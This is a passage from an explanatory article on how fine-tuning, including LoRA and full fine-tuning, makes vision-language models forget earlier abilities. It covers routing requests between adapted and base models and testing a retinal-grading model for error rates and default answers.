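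The learning rate also affects how much a model forgets. When full fine-tuning on the satellite images used a higher learning rate, the model kept 3.7% of its old accuracy instead of 55.0%. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that full fine-tuning of text models could match or beat LoRA's balance between learning and forgetting if the learning rate was low enough.

LoRA does not by itself prevent forgetting. Valverde and colleagues' adapter had only 0.6% as many weights as the model, yet the tuned model still mislabelled the images. In *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026), a model tuned with ordinary LoRA on one medical dataset lost more than 50% of its performance on that dataset after training on another medical field. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) tested vision-language models on a sequence of reasoning tasks and found that reinforcement learning does not reliably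 prevent forgetting either.

### Keeping the adapter separate

A team that uses LoRA can avoid damage to other tasks by keeping the added matrices, called an adapter, separate from the base model. The software turns the adapter on for the specialised task and off for everything else, so the base model answers other requests exactly as before. If each task has its own adapter, training one cannot harm another.

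Sending specialised requests to the adapted model and other requests to the base model works best when the software can easily tell them apart, for example because specialised requests come from a particular button or form. It is harder when one request combines several tasks. If a doctor asks for a retinal grade and a letter explaining it to the patient, the adapted model could produce the grade and the base model could write the letter. But the base model may misread the photograph unless it also receives the grade.

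Switching also cannot improve the base model. On the four-way choice between parts, returning to untuned Qwen3-VL-8B would raise accuracy from 24.1% to 31.7%, still less than half of Gemini's score.

### When the cost matters

Even extensive forgetting can be acceptable in a model used for only one task. If a clinic's software always sends one retinal photograph with the same prompt and accepts only five grades, the model does not need to be able to read charts or write captions. A full fine-tune may be the best choice if it gives the most accurate grades on photographs from the clinic's own cameras.

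Even then, a shifted default can do harm inside the trained task. A clinic that sees more advanced disease than the training hospital did could get too many "healthy" answers. The team should therefore check the error rate for each grade and test the model on blank images to see what it answers by default. Closed models need the blank-image test too. *MIRAGE* reports that the frontier models it tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average when asked about images that had not been supplied.

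Forgetting matters much more in an assistant that people can ask anything. After asking for a grade, a doctor may ask about the patient's medication, upload a different kind of scan or ask for the reasoning behind an answer. A closed general model can attempt all of these, so a tuned open model that replaces it has to pass tests on them as well as on grading.
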